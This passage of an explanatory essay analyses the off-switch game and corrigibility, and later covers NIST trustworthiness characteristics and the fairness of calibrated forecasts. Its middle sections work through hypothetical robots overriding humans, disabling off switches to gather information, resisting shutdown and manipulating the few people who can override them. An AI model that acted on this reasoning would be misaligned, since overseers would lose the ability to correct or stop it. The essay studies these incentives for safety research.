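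The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. At a probability of 0.99, deferring is worth 9.9 and acting 9.8, and at certainty they are equal. The advantage also depends on the human's choice carrying information about the action's value. If lightning switched off the robot half the time, regardless of that value, waiting would be worth only 1 in the original example, compared with 2 for acting.

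### When people make mistakes

Real people sometimes allow bad actions and stop good ones. If the human errs 20% of the time in each direction, deferring is worth

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4.0,

which is still better than 2. But suppose the robot becomes 95% sure that the action is good. Acting is now worth 9, while deferring is worth

0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 10 = 7.5,

so the robot overrides the human. In general, if the action is good with probability p and the human errs with probability e, deferring is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). Deferring beats acting only when p is below 1 − e. With a 20% error rate, the robot overrides above 80%, which is the point at which it considers itself more likely than the human to be right.

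Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. If the robot's 95% is calibrated, overriding the human gives the human more on average. But if the robot is overconfident and the true figure is 60%, overriding is worth 2, while deferring would have been worth 4. The robot may report its 95% honestly and still disregard the off switch when the human most needs it to work.

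Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty about goals matched the evidence. Exaggerating that uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Calibration therefore matters for beliefs about goals too, and designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

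The fixed error rate of 20% is a simplification. In their own model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the chance that the human allows an action of value U is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less rational human. If β gives an error rate of 20% when the action is worth ±10, the error rate at ±30 is only about 1.5%, and the robot overrides only when it is more than 98.5% sure. That is reassuring if people really do judge important matters better. A toddler doesn't, and neither does an official who can't follow a complicated plan.

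### What the human cannot see

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

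| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2, which gives an overall average of 1. The overall average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The best policy for a helpful assistant is therefore to act without asking half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational.

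Honest reporting helps in this case. If the assistant tells the user which code it has, she can choose correctly in all four situations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But they also show that an AI with limited communication may do best to defer less than it would if it couldn't communicate at all. A very capable system will probably know far more than it can explain, so the limited case is more realistic.

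They also note that the original result holds only if asking a human uses no time or other resources. Otherwise, the robot must weigh the benefit of asking against the resources it uses, as a model does when deciding whether to refer a scan to a doctor.

### When the list of possible goals is wrong

A robot can be uncertain only about the possibilities its programmers gave it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the robot's uncertainty by imagining that Nature draws the action's value from a probability distribution. In practice, programmers have to supply that distribution, and Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when they make a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns a human's goals while helping her.)

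In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe task worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on her preferences. The two possibilities are equally likely, and the robot doesn't know which is true. There is also a 10% chance that a programming error has flipped a sign, so that the robot values the −50 outcome at +54. A faulty robot always picks the risky task, because it expects to gain either 2 or 54. In half of these cases, or 5% of the total, the human loses 50, which reduces her average result by 2.5. The other 95% of cases are worth at most 2 each and add at most 1.9 to the average, so she loses on average whatever she orders.

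Giving her an off switch doesn't help. A faulty robot may treat her order to shut down as evidence about her preferences, but continuing is worth more than stopping under both preferences it considers possible. It is honestly uncertain about what she wants, but it doesn't consider the possibility of a flipped sign.

If engineers instead program the robot to obey every shutdown order automatically, the human can ask for the safe task and switch the robot off if it starts the risky one. She then gets a value of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. This works until the robot finds a way to complete the risky task without giving her a chance to use the switch. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward leads even a working robot to shut down instead of doing its job. A reward that exactly offsets what the robot would lose by shutting down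 fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit.

Carey argues that researchers should look for systems whose obedience requires only, for example, that one small, verified module works correctly, rather than that a whole prior is free of errors. The argument is strong because an off switch is meant for cases where other safeguards have failed, and a bad prior is one of those cases.

### Fully updated deference

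Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation. In their game, the human's use of the switch is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself. In the example with a 20% human error rate, deferring is worth 4.0. If studying the human would let the robot judge the action with 99% accuracy, disabling the switch and studying her before deciding is worth 10 × (0.6 − 0.01) = 5.9. The robot would do this while only 60% sure about the action, so uncertainty alone does not stop it from disabling the switch.

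Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Suppose an AI thinks that one of two goals is right, and that each is equally likely. Pursuing the right goal scores 100 and pursuing the wrong one scores 0. People left to themselves would score 60. If the AI chose a goal now, it would score 50 on average, which is less than 60, so it should accept being shut down. But it could instead avoid shutdown, watch people until it knew which goal was right, and then score nearly 100. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the beginning.

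Arbital explains why designers can't keep an AI deferring to people by making it believe that it can't learn the right goal by observation. The AI gains nothing by deferring unless it believes that what people do reflects the right goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them.

The dispute is mainly between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised the objection, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that is going to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Such an AI would have a reason to accept corrections about the colour but not about the paperclips.

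### Replies to the objections

Defenders reply that an AI that has learned the right goal makes no mistake by refusing to shut down, since people would get 100 instead of 60. On this view, the real danger is a prior that excludes the truth, as Carey describes. Critics can accept this and still object, because they want an off switch precisely because nobody knows how to write a prior sure to lead to the right goal. According to Arbital, if anyone did know, building an AI with that prior would be most of what remained of the alignment problem. Uncertainty about goals can therefore help a system learn a good goal, but it is a poor safeguard if the system starts with a bad set of possibilities.

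A more modest defence is that no real system will ever finish learning, so some uncertainty will always remain. That uncertainty might keep systems deferential long enough for researchers to improve how machines learn human values. This seems plausible for systems that have less information than their supervisors. But the off-switch calculation shows that a robot can override someone without being certain, as long as it estimates that its own judgement is more reliable than theirs.

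Later work mostly treats uncertainty as one requirement among several. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for a robot to leave its off switch alone. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds the two other conditions in its title. An agent with incomplete preferences does not rank some pairs of outcomes against each other, and being shut down and continuing to run could be one such pair. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can make up for losing another, so obeying a shutdown order could outweigh any amount of success at the task.

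Clark argues that even a correct goal may not protect human control. Suppose an AI maximizes the total welfare of eight billion people, ten of whom can override it. Even if manipulating those ten ruined their lives completely, the total would fall by only about one part in 800 million, so the AI would do it for any larger gain. The argument applies to an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in being corrected. An agent that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would also lose that benefit by manipulating them, and this loss would not shrink as the population grew. Clark's case therefore supports goal uncertainty, provided the agent really has it.

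### The NIST characteristics

Even a system that always deferred could leak medical records or treat people unfairly. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and says that developers must balance them. NIST is now revising the framework. For the eye clinic, honest and explained uncertainty contributes much more to some of these characteristics than to others.

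| Characteristic | What honest, explained uncertainty adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Warns of answers that are likely to be wrong | Whether enough answers are right |
| Safe | Gives a doctor or guardrail a reason to stop | The costs of each mistake, and whether anyone stops |
| Explainable and interpretable | Gives the reason for a doubt | The reasons for confident answers |
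| Accountable and transparent | Records how sure the system was | Who must answer for a mistake |
| Secure and resilient | May flag some strange inputs | Theft, tampering and inputs designed to produce confident errors |
| Privacy-enhanced | Little | Whether the clinic should hold or use the data |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Can show that forecasts are less certain for some groups | Who suffers from the errors |

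Honest uncertainty estimates contribute most to reliability, safety and explanation, but they can make accountability harder. If a patient given a 30% risk turns out to be ill, the vendor can say that three in ten such patients were expected to be. A regulator therefore needs records of many forecasts and a rule about who is responsible for them.

More accurate forecasts can do more harm to privacy. A shop might infer from a customer's purchases that she is 90% likely to be pregnant. This intrudes on her more if the shop's forecasts are well calibrated, because other people then have good reason to believe them.

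### A calibrated but unfair system

A calibrated system can be unfair. In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency suspends payments to anyone whose forecast risk of fraud is at least 50%. Its system gives every claimant a risk of either 60% or 20%. The claimants fall into two groups of 1,000, and in each group exactly 60% of those rated at 60% have committed fraud, as have exactly 20% of those rated at 20%.

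| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants given 60% | 500 | 100 |
| Claimants given 20% | 500 | 900 |
| Honest claimants | 600 | 760 |
| Honest claimants who lose their payments | 200 (33%) | 40 (5%) |

An honest person in group A is about six times as likely to lose their income as an honest person in group B. Multicalibration would not help, because the forecasts are already calibrated within both groups. The agency could argue that it treats everyone with a 60% risk alike. An honest claimant in group A could reply that she is more likely to lose her income because of what other people in her group have done.

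No realistic forecaster can fully satisfy both of them. Suppose that honest claimants had the same average forecast, h, in both groups, and that fraudulent claimants had the same average forecast, g. If the forecasts are calibrated, their overall average in each group equals that group's fraud rate, p, so

p = (1 − p)h + pg.

The two groups have different fraud rates, 40% and 24%, so the equation can hold for both only if h = 0 and g = 1, which means the forecaster never makes a mistake. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

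Honest figures do help the agency see what it is doing. A forecast of 60% means that 240 of the 600 people it suspends are innocent. The agency could respond by reviewing all 600 claims before stopping any payments, which would greatly reduce the harm without changing the forecasts.

The records used to check calibration can also be unfair. Suppose the true fraud rate is 30% in both groups, but investigators detect 80% of fraud in group A and only 40% in group B. The records will show fraud rates of 24% and 12%. A system perfectly calibrated to those records would give group A twice the average risk of group B, and no calibration test using the same records would reveal the error.
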